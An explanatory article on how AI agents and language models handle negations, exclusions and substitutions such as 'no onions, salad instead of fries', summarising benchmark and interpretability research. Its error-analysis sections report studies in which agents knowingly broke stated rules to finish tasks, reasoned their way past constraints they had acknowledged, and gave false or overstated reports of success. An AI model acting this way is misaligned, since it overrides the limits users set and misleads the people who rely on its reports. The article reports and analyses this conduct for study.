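# How AI agents handle negations, exceptions and substitutions in user requests

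## What do negations, exceptions and substitutions ask an agent to do?

An AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for a person, using a language model to decide on each step. Agents search shops, place orders, edit files and move robot arms. People instruct them in ordinary language and often say what they do not want, as in "no onions", "delete everything except the invoices" or "salad instead of fries". Such requests require the agent to depart from what it would otherwise do. They also tend to name the thing that should stay out of the result.

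### Language models, agents and tool calls

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In practice the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary the model computes a score, the logit, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

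probability of a token = e^(its logit) ÷ (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

In Jurafsky and Martin's example of a four-word vocabulary, the words "all", "the", "your" and "that" have logits, or scores, of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 after "So long and thanks for". Softmax turns these into probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. The program picks one token, usually by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Because softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, a low logit makes a token unlikely but not impossible. Telling a model to avoid a word can lower that word's score, but the model can still produce it.

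A prompt is the text that a person gives a model. Developers first train a model on enormous amounts of text, then fine-tune it on smaller, chosen collections. One kind of fine-tuning uses requests paired with suitable responses. Without it, a model may continue the text of a request instead of answering it. An early model, asked to translate "The small dog" into French, continued in English that the small dog crossed the road.

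A model becomes an agent when it can call other programs. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, took down a short definition from Hannah Moran of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models: "Agents are models using tools in a loop." Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop. The model never runs anything itself. It writes a structured request, the tool call; other software executes the call; the result goes back into the conversation as more text, and the model continues from there. For a restaurant the call might look like this:

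`place_order(item="burger meal", remove=["onions"], side="salad")`

The kitchen receives these fields and never the customer's sentence, so every edit in the sentence has to end up in a field.

### Three ways to edit a default

A default is what the agent does or picks when the user doesn't specify. It may come from the menu, the customer's earlier orders, or the tool, which can fill in a value when a call leaves a field blank. Exclusions, exceptions and substitutions all change what would have happened by default.

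In an exclusion, the user asks the agent to choose from a set but leave some members out. Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers*, write this as S \ E, meaning every candidate in the set S that is not in the excluded set E. They distinguish exclusion from ordinary negation, in which a statement and its denial cannot both be true. Someone who searches for "movies with Tom Hanks besides Forrest Gump" accepts that Hanks is in Forrest Gump and wants his other movies.

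An exception is a condition under which a stated rule does not apply, as in "send the report on Friday unless the figures are late". In English, the word "except" can introduce such a condition ("except when it rains") or remove a member from a set ("any tool except the knife"). Exceptions can have their own exceptions.

A substitution requires an agent to remove one value and add another. If D is the set of default items, a the usual item and b its replacement, the result is (D \ {a}) ∪ {b}. The agent must do both steps. If a user asks for salad instead of fries, an agent that only removes the fries delivers a meal without a side, and one that only adds the salad charges the user for two sides.

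A single order can contain a negation, an exception and a substitution: "My usual burger meal, no onions, salad instead of fries, but fries are fine if you are out of salad." In this example, the customer's usual meal is a burger with lettuce, onions and pickles, plus fries and a cola.

| Words | Operation | Salad in stock | Salad out of stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| "My usual burger meal" | Load the default | Burger with lettuce, onions, pickles; fries; cola | Burger with lettuce, onions, pickles; fries; cola |
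| "no onions" | Exclusion | Burger with lettuce, pickles; fries; cola | Burger with lettuce, pickles; fries; cola |
| "salad instead of fries" | Substitution | Burger with lettuce, pickles; salad; cola | Burger with lettuce, pickles; no side available yet; cola |
| "but fries are fine if you are out of salad" | Exception to the substitution | **Burger with lettuce, pickles; salad; cola** | **Burger with lettuce, pickles; fries; cola** |

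The last row shows the correct final orders. They differ only in the side dish, because the exception cancels only the substitution. An agent that finds no salad and reverts to the entire usual order would bring back the onions as well as the fries.

Whether the agent should order fries depends on what is in stock, so it has to check before ordering. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026) includes among its failure types agents giving up on conditional requests when they could have checked the condition with a tool or already had the information. If the restaurant has run out of fries too, the customer hasn't said what to order instead, so the agent should ask.

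### How far a negation reaches

Linguists use the term "negation cue" for a word or affix that expresses negation, such as "not", "never", "without" or the "un-" in "unsalted". *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (2026) also includes expressions of several words, such as "no longer" and "with the exception of". Some verbs negate through their meaning alone, as "skip" does in "skip the onions". *Negation-Instance Based Evaluation of End-to-End Negation Resolution* (2021) defines a cue's scope as the part of the sentence that the cue affects. Mistakes about scope lead to wrong orders even when the agent has noticed the cue.

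In the order "two burgers, no onions or pickles on the first one", "no" covers both ingredients. Arkoudas, Guenon des Mesnards and colleagues (2022), in *PIZZA*, interpret "no peppers or onions" the same way in their collection of pizza orders. The phrase "on the first one" limits the exclusion to one burger, so the correct result is one burger without onions and pickles and one with both. An agent that ends the scope of "no" too early leaves pickles on the first burger, while one that extends it too far removes ingredients the customer wanted on the second.

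An agent can also apply a negation too broadly, to the whole order instead of an item in it. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2022) annotated fast-food conversations in *Dialogue Meaning Representation for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems*. In one, a customer who had ordered a sandwich with butter and onions then said "I want no toppings, instead order me a soda". The customer wants to keep the sandwich, remove its toppings and add a soda. A system that attaches the negation to the order instead of the toppings cancels the sandwich too. Hu and colleagues avoided this by allowing a negation to attach only to items.

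The scope of "no onions" in the burger meal is unclear if the side salad also comes with onions. The customer may want onions left off only the burger (the narrow reading) or out of the whole meal (the wide reading). On the wide reading, the order of the edits matters, because if an agent removes the onions before swapping in the salad, the salad will still have onions. The wording doesn't show which reading is right, though a note about an allergy would.

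Sometimes a negation cue does not deny the action. *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) gives the example "They didn't release the UFO files until 2008", which means that they did release the files, in 2008. "Don't bring the fries until the burger is ready" is likewise a request to bring the fries, but only once the burger is ready.

### What an exclusion leaves open

"No onions" determines the result completely, but "Book me a weekend in any city but Madrid" rules out only one city and leaves the agent to choose among the others. Linguists call this use of "any" free choice, and *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024) illustrates it with "Pick any card".

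Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, describe the same two requirements in the question "What is not the capital of Spain?" A good answer excludes Madrid and also offers something of the right kind, such as Paris. Naming a dish or a river would exclude Madrid too, but it would be useless. The traveller has even fewer suitable options, because budget and flight time matter even though the request mentions neither.

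People usually exclude an option because they would otherwise be likely to get it. The traveller says "but Madrid" because Madrid is the likely suggestion. The excluded option is therefore often the default, and an agent that overlooks the exclusion will then choose it much more often than the one time in fifty expected from a random pick among fifty cities. A substitution names the replacement, so the agent does not have to choose one.

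### Four places where an error can enter

If a customer asks for no onions and the burger arrives with them, the agent may have misunderstood the request, stopped applying it by the time it ordered, or chosen the wrong action. Its report to the customer may also be wrong.

The scope mistakes above are errors of understanding, but an agent must also retain the instruction. The request, menus, search results and earlier tool calls all sit in one growing text, and a few words near its beginning must still influence the scores the model assigns to tokens thousands of positions later. *Beyond Perfect APIs* (2026) reports that agents frequently overlook explicit instructions about dependencies between actions, such as turning a lamp on, if it is off, before changing its colour. From the outside, though, an instruction that has lost its effect looks the same as one the agent registered and set aside.

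Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Unfinished-Bench*, distinguished the two. They placed 12 models in simulated workplaces and gave them tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, such as making a payment that still lacked a signature. In the runs that pressed the agent to continue until the task was done, the models broke rules from internal documents in 43.6% of cases. In 98.3% of those violations, the rule had appeared on the agent's screen before the agent first used a work tool. A second model judged a sample of 98 violations and found that in 87 the agent had written the rule down before acting. Most of these errors were therefore in choosing what to do, and stating the rule more clearly would probably have changed little. When the user stated the same rule in the request, which is closer to asking for "no onions", the models broke it in 8.5% of cases. A burger order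 also lacks the conflict built into every task in the study, since an agent can leave out the onions and still deliver the meal.

*AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a similar pattern, called half-acknowledgment, in which the agent identifies a constraint and then finds reasons to proceed anyway. Other wrong actions involve no such reasoning. In an example from *HINTBench* (2026), a booking tool needs the party size, but the agent omits it and the tool applies an incorrect default. Similarly, an agent that understood "salad instead of fries" can still order fries if it leaves the `side` field empty and the restaurant's tool fills in fries by default.

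The agent's final report can be false whether or not its action was right. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 69.3% of the misleading claims it collected as overstatements of success. In one case, an agent raised a service's default limit from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see all the findings. The page sent its own limit of 100 with every search, so the new default never took effect. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), false reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% when the experimenters withdrew a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system.

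### Why a finished task can hide a broken exclusion

The customer or the software can notice a missing item, but a broken exclusion usually leaves nothing missing. If a customer asks for a burger without onions and the agent orders one with onions, the burger is still a valid product, the payment goes through, and the tool returns a confirmation. A check for a burger, a side and a drink still passes. In an example from *HINTBench*, the user asks the agent to delete an old draft, and the agent deletes both the draft and the final proposal. Anyone who checks only that the draft is gone will conclude that the agent succeeded.

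Many tests of agents have this weakness because they compare the final state of a database with the expected one. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, re-examined three models on a widely used set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. They compared what the agent read, what it changed and what it told the user with one another and with the rules. Between 27% and 78% of the runs that the original test counted as successes contained a violation. These figures include many violations besides broken exclusions, such as false statements about company policy, and a language model did the judging. They therefore show how much a check of the outcome can miss, but not how often agents break exclusions.

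*Willful Disobedience* (2026) found at least one procedural violation in 48 of 58 runs in which an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, got a perfect score. Customers would not notice many of these violations, such as writing a message and calling a tool in the same step. A check for the onions needs the customer's own list of what must be absent, and a check on the side dish also needs a record of whether the restaurant had salad when the agent placed the order.

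## How often do models misread a negated question?

The simplest way to test whether a model registers a negation is to ask it a question with and without the negation and compare the answers. A model that names Madrid as the capital of Spain should name something else when asked what is not the capital. In a 2026 test of eight models, between 37% and 71% of the answers stayed the same. The questions were unusual, though, so these figures are weaker evidence about real requests than they seem.

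### The same question with and without "not"

Yoon and colleagues built 105,048 pairs of questions from six standard benchmarks, two covering facts about the world, two requiring logical reasoning and two asking about images. A program added "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" to each question and left the rest of the input unchanged. "What is the capital of India?" became "What isn't the capital of India?", and a question about a photograph became "What is not the color of the clean shirt?"

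The scoring had three stages. The first checked whether the model answered the original question correctly, and only correctly answered questions went further. Without this step, a wrong answer to the negated question could mean that the model lacked the relevant knowledge. *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, by Kim, Koo and Lim, criticises earlier studies for confusing this lack of knowledge with a failure to handle negation. The second stage measured the answer change rate, the share of the remaining questions for which the answer changed under negation. The third checked whether the changed answer was of the right kind, such as a city for a question about capitals.

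| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Same answer repeated under negation | Changed answers of the right kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3% | 71.1% | 87.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6% | 60.9% | 94.3% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4% | 54.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9% | 52.6% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3% | 52.0% | 95.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2% | 47.1% | 96.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3% | 39.7% | 95.3% |
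| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8% | 37.4% | 97.8% |

GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 are the only commercial models in the table, and neither is the strongest model of late 2026. The other six are open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the number in each name is its size in billions of parameters. The usual error was to repeat the original answer. When models did change their answer, they almost always offered something suitable.

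The averages give every benchmark equal weight, even SynthWorlds, a set of reasoning questions that supplies only 840 of the 105,048 pairs. Both commercial models did worst on SynthWorlds. Without it, the repetition rate would be about 49% for GPT-5.6 Luna and 35% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna also judged all the answers, including its own. Three of the researchers checked 240 examples answered by Gemma 3 12B and agreed with 96% of Luna's decisions, so the scoring is probably sound, at least for Gemma's answers.

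The open-weight models repeated their original answer more often when they had been more confident in it. Models also favoured certain replies to negated questions. A model that tends to say "Paris" when asked which city is not a given country's capital will be right for Spain and wrong for France. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 53.2% of cases when its favoured reply differed from the original answer, but in only 34.2% when the two were the same. Some of the successes may therefore have been favoured replies that happened to differ from the excluded answer.

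### Choosing between two answers

In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a stricter format. They gave six small open-weight models unfinished sentences such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared the logits of two possible next words. One word was correct for the negated sentence and the other for the same sentence without "not", so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers wrote 162 questions and put each into four templates.

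On the sentences without negation, the models preferred the correct word in 91.8% to 96.5% of cases. With negation, accuracy fell to between 45.2% and 57.6%, about the same as random guessing between two options. A typical error was "An animal that cannot fly is a bird".

Adding the negation still shifted the logits towards the correct word in 95% to 98% of pairs, but often by too little to put that word ahead. A test that records only the final answer cannot distinguish a model that responded too weakly to the "not" from one that missed it.

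### Do some negation cues cause more errors?

Yoon and colleagues do not report separate results for their four cues. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) compares cues directly, using yes-or-no questions about what follows from a statement. One item pairs the statement that Savir must be at the party with the question "Is it incorrect that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The right answer is no. Another version replaces "incorrect" with "not correct", which, read literally, does not change the right answer.

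Across 29 models, accuracy was 52.3% when questions used "incorrect" or "invalid" and 33.6% when they used "not correct" or "not valid". Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 17.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost nearly 60 points. The drop may mean that models handle negative prefixes better than the word "not", but the "not" questions are also ambiguous. In English, "Is it not correct that...?" often invites agreement, and a listener who thinks the statement is correct will say yes. Sonnet's share of yes answers rose from 23.5% to 84.5% when the wording changed. If Sonnet had merely become confused, it would have scored near 50%, so a score of 17.5% suggests that it was consistently answering a different question, probably the one many English speakers would have heard.

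Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. It may also explain why models scored only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?", though they scored 56.5% on "Is it not probable that...?", which can also invite agreement. Many models also tended to give the same answer, yes or no, regardless of the question. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered yes to 98.3% of both the questions with "incorrect" or "invalid" and those with "not".

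A reading test without this ambiguity shows almost no difference. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* tested BERT-large, an older and much smaller language model, on questions about passages containing negations. After ordinary training for the task, the model scored 47.0% on passages with affixes such as "un-", 46.9% on those with single words such as "not" and 44.6% on those with longer expressions such as "no longer". So there is little reason to expect an agent to obey "unsalted" more reliably than "not salted".

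### Do models approve of what someone should not do?

Hasan and colleagues also cite another audit's finding that open models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation and 100% under compound negation, but the audit supports a much weaker conclusion.

*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery for his daughter and could rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal, such as "He should rob the store" or "He should not rob the store". Elkins and Chun counted agreement with the first and disagreement with the second as endorsing the robbery. By this measure, the four small open-weight models endorsed actions like the robbery in 24% of cases when the proposal said "should" and in 77% when it said "should not".

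In their actual replies, the small models disagreed with about 76% of the "should" proposals and 77% of the "should not" proposals. They gave nearly the same reply either way, which is a serious failure to respond to "not". This may reflect a habit of disagreeing, similar to the preference for yes or no that Hasan and colleagues found, and it does not show that the models favoured robbery.

Human coding of 198 responses by two annotators confirms that the original measure was too crude. Of the 102 responses that the measure had counted as endorsements, 39 did not really endorse the action, and in 25 of those the model's written reasoning opposed it. After correcting for this, Elkins and Chun estimate genuine support across all the models at 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not".

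The 100% figure comes from proposals such as "He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store". This sentence contains only one "not", although it is labeled "compound negation". It also adds a condition and shifts attention from the robbery to the daughter, and a model might disagree with it because the daughter would not be saved. Elkins and Chun therefore do not attribute the result to negation alone, and the audit cannot show whether two negations are harder than one. The corrected estimate of genuine support for these proposals is 42%.

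Commercial models were steadier on average, but not uniformly. By the uncorrected measure, endorsement rose from 25% to 34% among American models when "should" became "should not", but fell from 37% to 21% among Chinese models. *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports an 80% endorsement rate among small open models for "should not" proposals. That figure is probably also too high, because the audit uses the same agree-or-disagree measure.

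### Do larger models make fewer errors?

In the early 2020s, negation seemed to be an exception to the rule that larger language models perform better. Jang, Ye and Seo reported that performance on negated prompts fell as models grew, a pattern called inverse scaling. Elkins and Chun cite this finding as background to their audit. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) examined how models including GPT-3 handle negation. According to Hasan and colleagues' summary, larger models did no better or even did worse, and only fine-tuning on instructions eased the problem.

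Zhang, Yasunaga and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Positive Scaling* that as models scaled up, their performance on negated questions could fall, rise, or fall at first and then recover.

Recent results give little support to the idea that larger models generally do worse. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the share of repeated answers fell from 61% to 53% to 37% as Gemma 3 grew from 4 to 12 to 27 billion parameters. Each model was tested only on questions it had first answered correctly, so the three were not scored on identical questions. The improvement is still large, although even the largest model repeated more than a third of its answers. Elkins and Chun's audit of 16 models found only a weak and inconsistent link between size and stability. The smallest models in that audit also ran in a compressed form, which could have affected their answers.

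### What changes when models can reason first?

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before answering, and agents often do so before they act. Most of the tests above either prevented this or leave its role unclear. Zhou and colleagues compared scores for the next token, so the models could not reason first. Hasan and colleagues switched reasoning off wherever they could. In the 16-model audit, Elkins and Chun made the models state their decision before explaining it. Yoon and colleagues do not say, even in their appendix on evaluation, whether the models could reason first, so their repetition rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 may not apply when those models reason.

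Reasoning often helped when researchers compared models with and without it. Elkins and Chun measured how far a model's endorsement rate for each dilemma moved between the wordings. The average gap was 47 percentage points for Grok 4.1 without reasoning and 20 points for the version with reasoning. In the companion audit, other model families improved less, and in some scenarios reasoning made the answers less stable. The paired versions may also differ in their training, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

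*Not What You Meant* (2026) reports more encouraging results from logic programs, where "not" can have several precise meanings. Under one, a statement counts as false if nothing proves it. The researchers told models which meaning to use, then checked the written reasoning at the steps where the choice mattered. They found no contradictions from three frontier models where the reasoning was explicit enough to check. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that was 262 of 480 cases. Open models had more trouble applying the specified meaning. Few users define "not" so carefully, but the results show that strong models can apply negation consistently when its meaning is explicit and they work through the steps.

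### From odd questions to real requests

People rarely ask an agent questions like "What is not the capital of Spain?" A person who read it might assume a typing error and answer Madrid. Yoon and colleagues screened their questions for grammar and clear meaning, but they told the judge to accept questions that would be unusual in conversation. A model that gave the same answer with and without "not" could therefore have overlooked the word or treated it as a mistake. In a real request, such as one for a burger with no onions, the reason for the negation is usually obvious, so it is unlikely to look like a mistake.

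The question about Spain also requires the model to work out the excluded answer, whereas "any city but Madrid" names it. The closest everyday equivalent is a request such as "Don't book the hotel we stayed in last year", where the agent must identify the hotel before it can avoid it. The test doesn't cover requests like "no onions", where having the forbidden word in the prompt may make the model more likely to produce it.

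The moral dilemmas are even less like an agent's work. Elkins and Chun asked models to judge what a third person should do, and state that they did not test whether models obey instructions. Lee and colleagues did test obedience, in simulated workplaces, and found that models broke user-stated rules in 8.5% of cases. That is far below the repetition rates in Yoon and colleagues' test. The tasks differ too much to compare the rates directly, but the gap is a good reason not to expect an agent to ignore half of all exclusions.

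The link between confidence and repetition is more likely to matter in practice, because users often exclude the default option. If the pattern holds for requests, agents will break exclusions most often when users rule out the item the agent would have chosen most confidently.

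## Why does a model give the answer it was told to avoid?

When a model is asked what is not the capital of Spain and answers "Madrid", it has usually processed the "not", but the word's effect was too weak to override the most likely answer. Three studies from 2026 traced how this happens inside small open-weight models. All three found that the outcome is determined in the middle and late stages of the calculation, but they attribute the error to different parts of the model.

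### How a model arrives at its next word

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token of the prompt as a long list of numbers, called a vector, and revises these vectors in a series of layers. The models in the three studies have roughly 30 to 50 layers.

Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward layer. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. In "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", a head working at "amphibian" can bring in information from "not". Each head divides its attention among the current token and those before it, in shares that add up to 100%. The feed-forward layer, which consists of many small units called neurons, then processes each token's vector separately and can add related information, such as the names of particular amphibians.

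All these parts add their output to the same vector, and the model computes the logits for the next word from the vector at the last token of the prompt. Researchers can therefore work out how much each part raised or lowered the logit of "frog". They can also convert an unfinished vector into logits to see which words have the highest logits at that stage, a technique called the logit lens.

Such measurements don't show whether the information they find affects the answer, so researchers test that with activation patching. They run the model on two prompts that differ only in the negation, copy the output of one component, such as an attention head, from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. If copying a head's output from "What is the capital of Spain?" into the run on "What is not the capital of Spain?" changes the answer to Madrid, that head carried some of the effect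 of "not".

### Does the model suppress a concept or build its opposite?

Zhou and colleagues considered two ways a model might complete the sentence about the amphibian. Under the suppression hypothesis, the model raises the scores of animals in general and then lowers those of amphibians. Under the construction hypothesis, it builds a representation of "not an amphibian", which then raises the scores of suitable animals, such as mammals. They found that Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B use both methods, but mostly construction.

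Information about the "not" reaches the negated word in the early layers. By layer 4, the vector at "amphibian" indicated almost perfectly whether the sentence contained a negation. Attention heads in the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama, then carry the combined information about the word and its negation to the end of the prompt. Disabling attention in those layers sharply reduced accuracy on negated sentences.

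Under the logit lens, the output of these heads raised the score of "solid" for "not gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". A second language model searched the ten most strongly raised words at each of nine layers. In more than 80% of the examples, it found at least one word related to "not Y", where Y is the negated concept. In the same search of the most strongly lowered words, it found terms related to Y itself, such as "Europeans" for "Europe", in more than 30% of the examples.

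This comparison supports construction but may exaggerate its lead. Far more words fit "not a gas" than fit "gas", so a search for words that fit "not a gas" is more likely to succeed by chance. The criteria given to the judging model were also lenient. In one example, "remaining" was counted as evidence for "not biodegradable", with the explanation that something that remains has not decomposed.

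### How late attention heads override the negation

These models chose the correct word in only about half of the negated sentences, as the previous section described. To find out whether the negation had any effect in the other half, Zhou and colleagues defined a measure they call sensitivity. It compares each negated sentence with a version that says "indeed" instead of "not". For the amphibian example, the starting point is the lead of the right answer over the wrong one:

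lead = logit("dog") − logit("frog")

Accuracy on negated sentences is the share of those sentences in which this lead is above zero. Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which the lead is larger with "not" than with "indeed". Suppose the lead of "dog" over "frog" is −6 with "indeed" and −1 with "not". Softmax turns a logit difference into a ratio of probabilities, so "frog" is about 400 times as likely as "dog" with "indeed" and less than three times as likely with "not". The pair counts as sensitive, even though the model still answers "frog".

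The figures of 95% to 98% in the previous section use this measure. It records only the direction of the shift, so a tiny improvement counts as much as a large one. Still, a model that ignored "not" would not move in the right direction so consistently.

Some heads in the later layers, which Zhou and colleagues call shortcut attention heads, work against the correction. Words such as "amphibian" and "frog" often occur together in text, and these heads raise the score of "frog" whether or not the sentence contains a "not". To switch the heads off, the researchers let the last token attend only to itself and a meaningless marker at the start of the text, in every layer from a chosen point to the end. This stopped the heads from bringing in information from "amphibian".

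| Model | Accuracy on negated sentences | With late attention switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 49.7% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 54.0% | 68.7% |

The models therefore contained better answers than they gave. The table slightly overstates the method's benefit, because it shows the result for whichever starting layer worked best on these same questions. The models still got about a third of the negated sentences wrong, so the shortcut heads cannot be the only cause.

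Attention heads that help a model handle negation can be close to heads that interfere with it. In Llama, disabling attention around layer 14 damaged the handling of negation, while disabling it around layer 17 improved it. The shortcut also seems to form early in training. Across saved copies of OLMo 2, accuracy on negated sentences fell sharply at first, then partly recovered and levelled off. A model apparently learns which words go together before it learns when a "not" should override that association.

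### From "not" to a favoured alternative

Yoon and colleagues traced the effect of the negation further, to the model's choice of a particular replacement. They mainly studied Gemma 3 12B, in cases where it had successfully changed its answer. They used activation patching to measure how much of the effect each route through the prompt carried, on a scale where 100% would fully restore the model's original preference.

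In "What is not the capital of Spain?", "not" affects the answer more through "the capital of", the words that determine the kind of answer, than by acting directly on the last token. Undoing the step from "not" to these words, in layers 8 to 11, moved the model's preference back by 15.1%. Undoing the step from these words to the last token, in layers 22 to 25, moved it back by 21.9%. Undoing the direct route from "not" to the last token moved it back by only 1.3%.

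Negating a question changes the last token's vector in much the same way for every question. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the vector for each original question from the vector for its negated version and compared the differences. The differences pointed in similar directions, with an average similarity of 0.85 to their mean, where 1 would be identical. They call this shared direction the negation signal. When they removed it from the last token's vector, the original answer returned in up to 48.6% of cases.

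A signal that hardly varies between questions cannot specify Paris or any other answer. It instead changes what later parts of the model do:

- Some attention heads normally fetch the original answer by attending to "Spain". Under negation they attend to it less, which weakens the support for Madrid.
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and raise the scores of cities in general. For a question about colour, one such head raised "color", "colour" and "pigment".
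- A small set of feed-forward neurons shifts the preference towards particular members of the category, such as Paris.

The neurons tend to favour the same candidates even when the original answers differ, which explains the favoured replies in the previous section. In the accounts of human negation that Yoon and colleagues cite, a person recalls that Madrid is the capital and uses that to decide what to exclude. The model instead weakens its recall of Madrid and moves towards a city the neurons favour. If that city happens to be the original answer, no later step reliably rules it out.

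The evidence for this account is strongest in the two Gemma models. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the signal had no effect at the layer chosen for the main comparison, but it had some effect at an earlier layer. In Qwen3.5 9B, removing the signal restored the original answer in about 12% of cases.

### Why confident answers are harder to exclude

When Gemma 3 12B repeated its original answer, the same changes were weaker. In one of the heads that fetch the answer, the share of attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6% when the model succeeded, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% when it failed.

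Yoon and colleagues then artificially strengthened the correction in 606 cases where the model had repeated itself. Stopping five of the fetching heads from drawing on the answer-related words eliminated only 5% of the repetitions. Doubling the negation's effect on 256 selected neurons eliminated 41%. Doing both eliminated 42%, so almost all of the improvement came from the neurons.

Doubling these neurons' response mainly suppressed the original answer, although the researchers describe the neurons as promoting alternatives. In a separate test on cases where the model had already succeeded, the doubling cut the probability of the original answer by a typical factor of nearly 4,000 and that of the alternative by a factor of about three. The alternative became more likely relative to the original answer mostly because the original answer's probability fell so much further.

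A correction that is too weak would explain why models repeat confident answers more often. Suppose the negation cuts Madrid's lead over the best alternative by 4 logits. If the lead was 3, the answer changes, but if it was 7, the model still answers Madrid. The correction was smaller in the cases where models failed.

Part of this explanation remains unproven. Yoon and colleagues tested whether the heads that fetch the answer supported it more strongly in the cases that later failed. They found no clear difference in three models, and in Gemma 3 4B the support was weaker in the failures. The extra confidence must come from somewhere else in the model. The link between confidence and repetition is still a correlation, but it was strong enough for the researchers to build a training method on it.

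### Semantic pressure

Orders to avoid a word differ from questions containing "not". Rana (2026) studied such orders in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, using Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt contained an item to complete with one word, such as "The capital of France is ___" or "Spill the ___", and the instruction "Do not use the word" followed by the expected answer. The model gave 16 responses to each of 2,500 items, or 40,000 in total.

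Rana calls the probability that the model would produce a word if nobody had forbidden it the word's semantic pressure, written P0. To calculate it, the model processes the item without the prohibition. The probabilities of all the ways of writing the word are then added up:

P0 = sum over spellings of [P(spelling) × P(the word ends there)]

The spellings include "Paris", "paris" and "PARIS", each with and without a space in front. The second factor excludes longer words such as "Parisian".

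The violation rate rose with the pressure. Rana fitted this formula to the 40,000 responses:

p(violation) = sigmoid(−2.95 + 2.76 × P0), where sigmoid(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

| P0 | −2.95 + 2.76 × P0 | Violation rate from the formula | Measured rate for similar items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −2.67 | 6% | 5% (P0 below 0.2) |
| 0.5 | −1.57 | 17% | 21% (P0 from 0.4 to 0.6) |
| 0.9 | −0.47 | 39% | 44% (P0 of 0.8 or more) |

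The formula fits average violation rates well but is a poor guide to any single item, since items with the same pressure had very different rates. Prohibitions clearly helped where the pressure was high. A word that the model would otherwise have used nine times in ten appeared about four times in ten when it was prohibited.

Violation rates are probably lower for ordinary requests. Each test item had one natural answer, and the prohibition ruled it out, so the model had to choose between disobeying and giving a worse answer. A request for "no onions" creates no such conflict. The relationship between pressure and violations is more likely to hold for ordinary requests. When an agent writes an order and reaches `side="`, the semantic pressure of "fries" is the probability that the agent would have filled in fries if the customer had not mentioned the side, which is high when fries are the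 default.

Rana also found where in the model prohibitions fail. The logit lens gave the forbidden word a probability near zero through most of the model's 28 layers, and that probability rose only in the last six. For high-pressure items, the word's final probability without the prohibition was about 0.93, both for items where the model obeyed once the prohibition was added and for those where it didn't. Adding the prohibition lowered the probability to 0.22 where the model obeyed, but only to 0.86 where it didn't.

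In the final layer, the feed-forward part added 9.7 logits to the forbidden word when the model obeyed and 12.4 when it disobeyed. Attention subtracted only 1.2 and 0.8 logits, respectively. Some difference between the two cases is inevitable, because a violation by definition requires the word to keep a high probability. But this does not explain why the cases diverge so late, or why most of the difference in that layer comes from the feed-forward part.

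### Does naming a word make the model say it?

People who try not to think of a white bear often think of one. Some researchers suspect a similar effect in language models, because an instruction such as "do not mention Paris" puts "Paris" in the prompt. If naming the word primes the model to produce it, the prohibition could make the model more likely to mention Paris than if it had been given no instruction.

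Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, reported such a rebound in open models, from GPT-2 Small to models with about 20 billion parameters. They told each model not to mention a word, added up to 1,024 tokens of other text, and measured the word's probability. They traced most of the rebound to 15 to 20 attention heads, mainly in the middle layers. However, their main measure compares the word's probability soon after the instruction with its probability after the longest stretches of other text. A word that has just appeared tends to be more likely for a while even if nobody has forbidden it, so this comparison can't show that the prohibition backfired. One of the nine models, GPT-OSS-20B, showed little or no rebound even by this measure.

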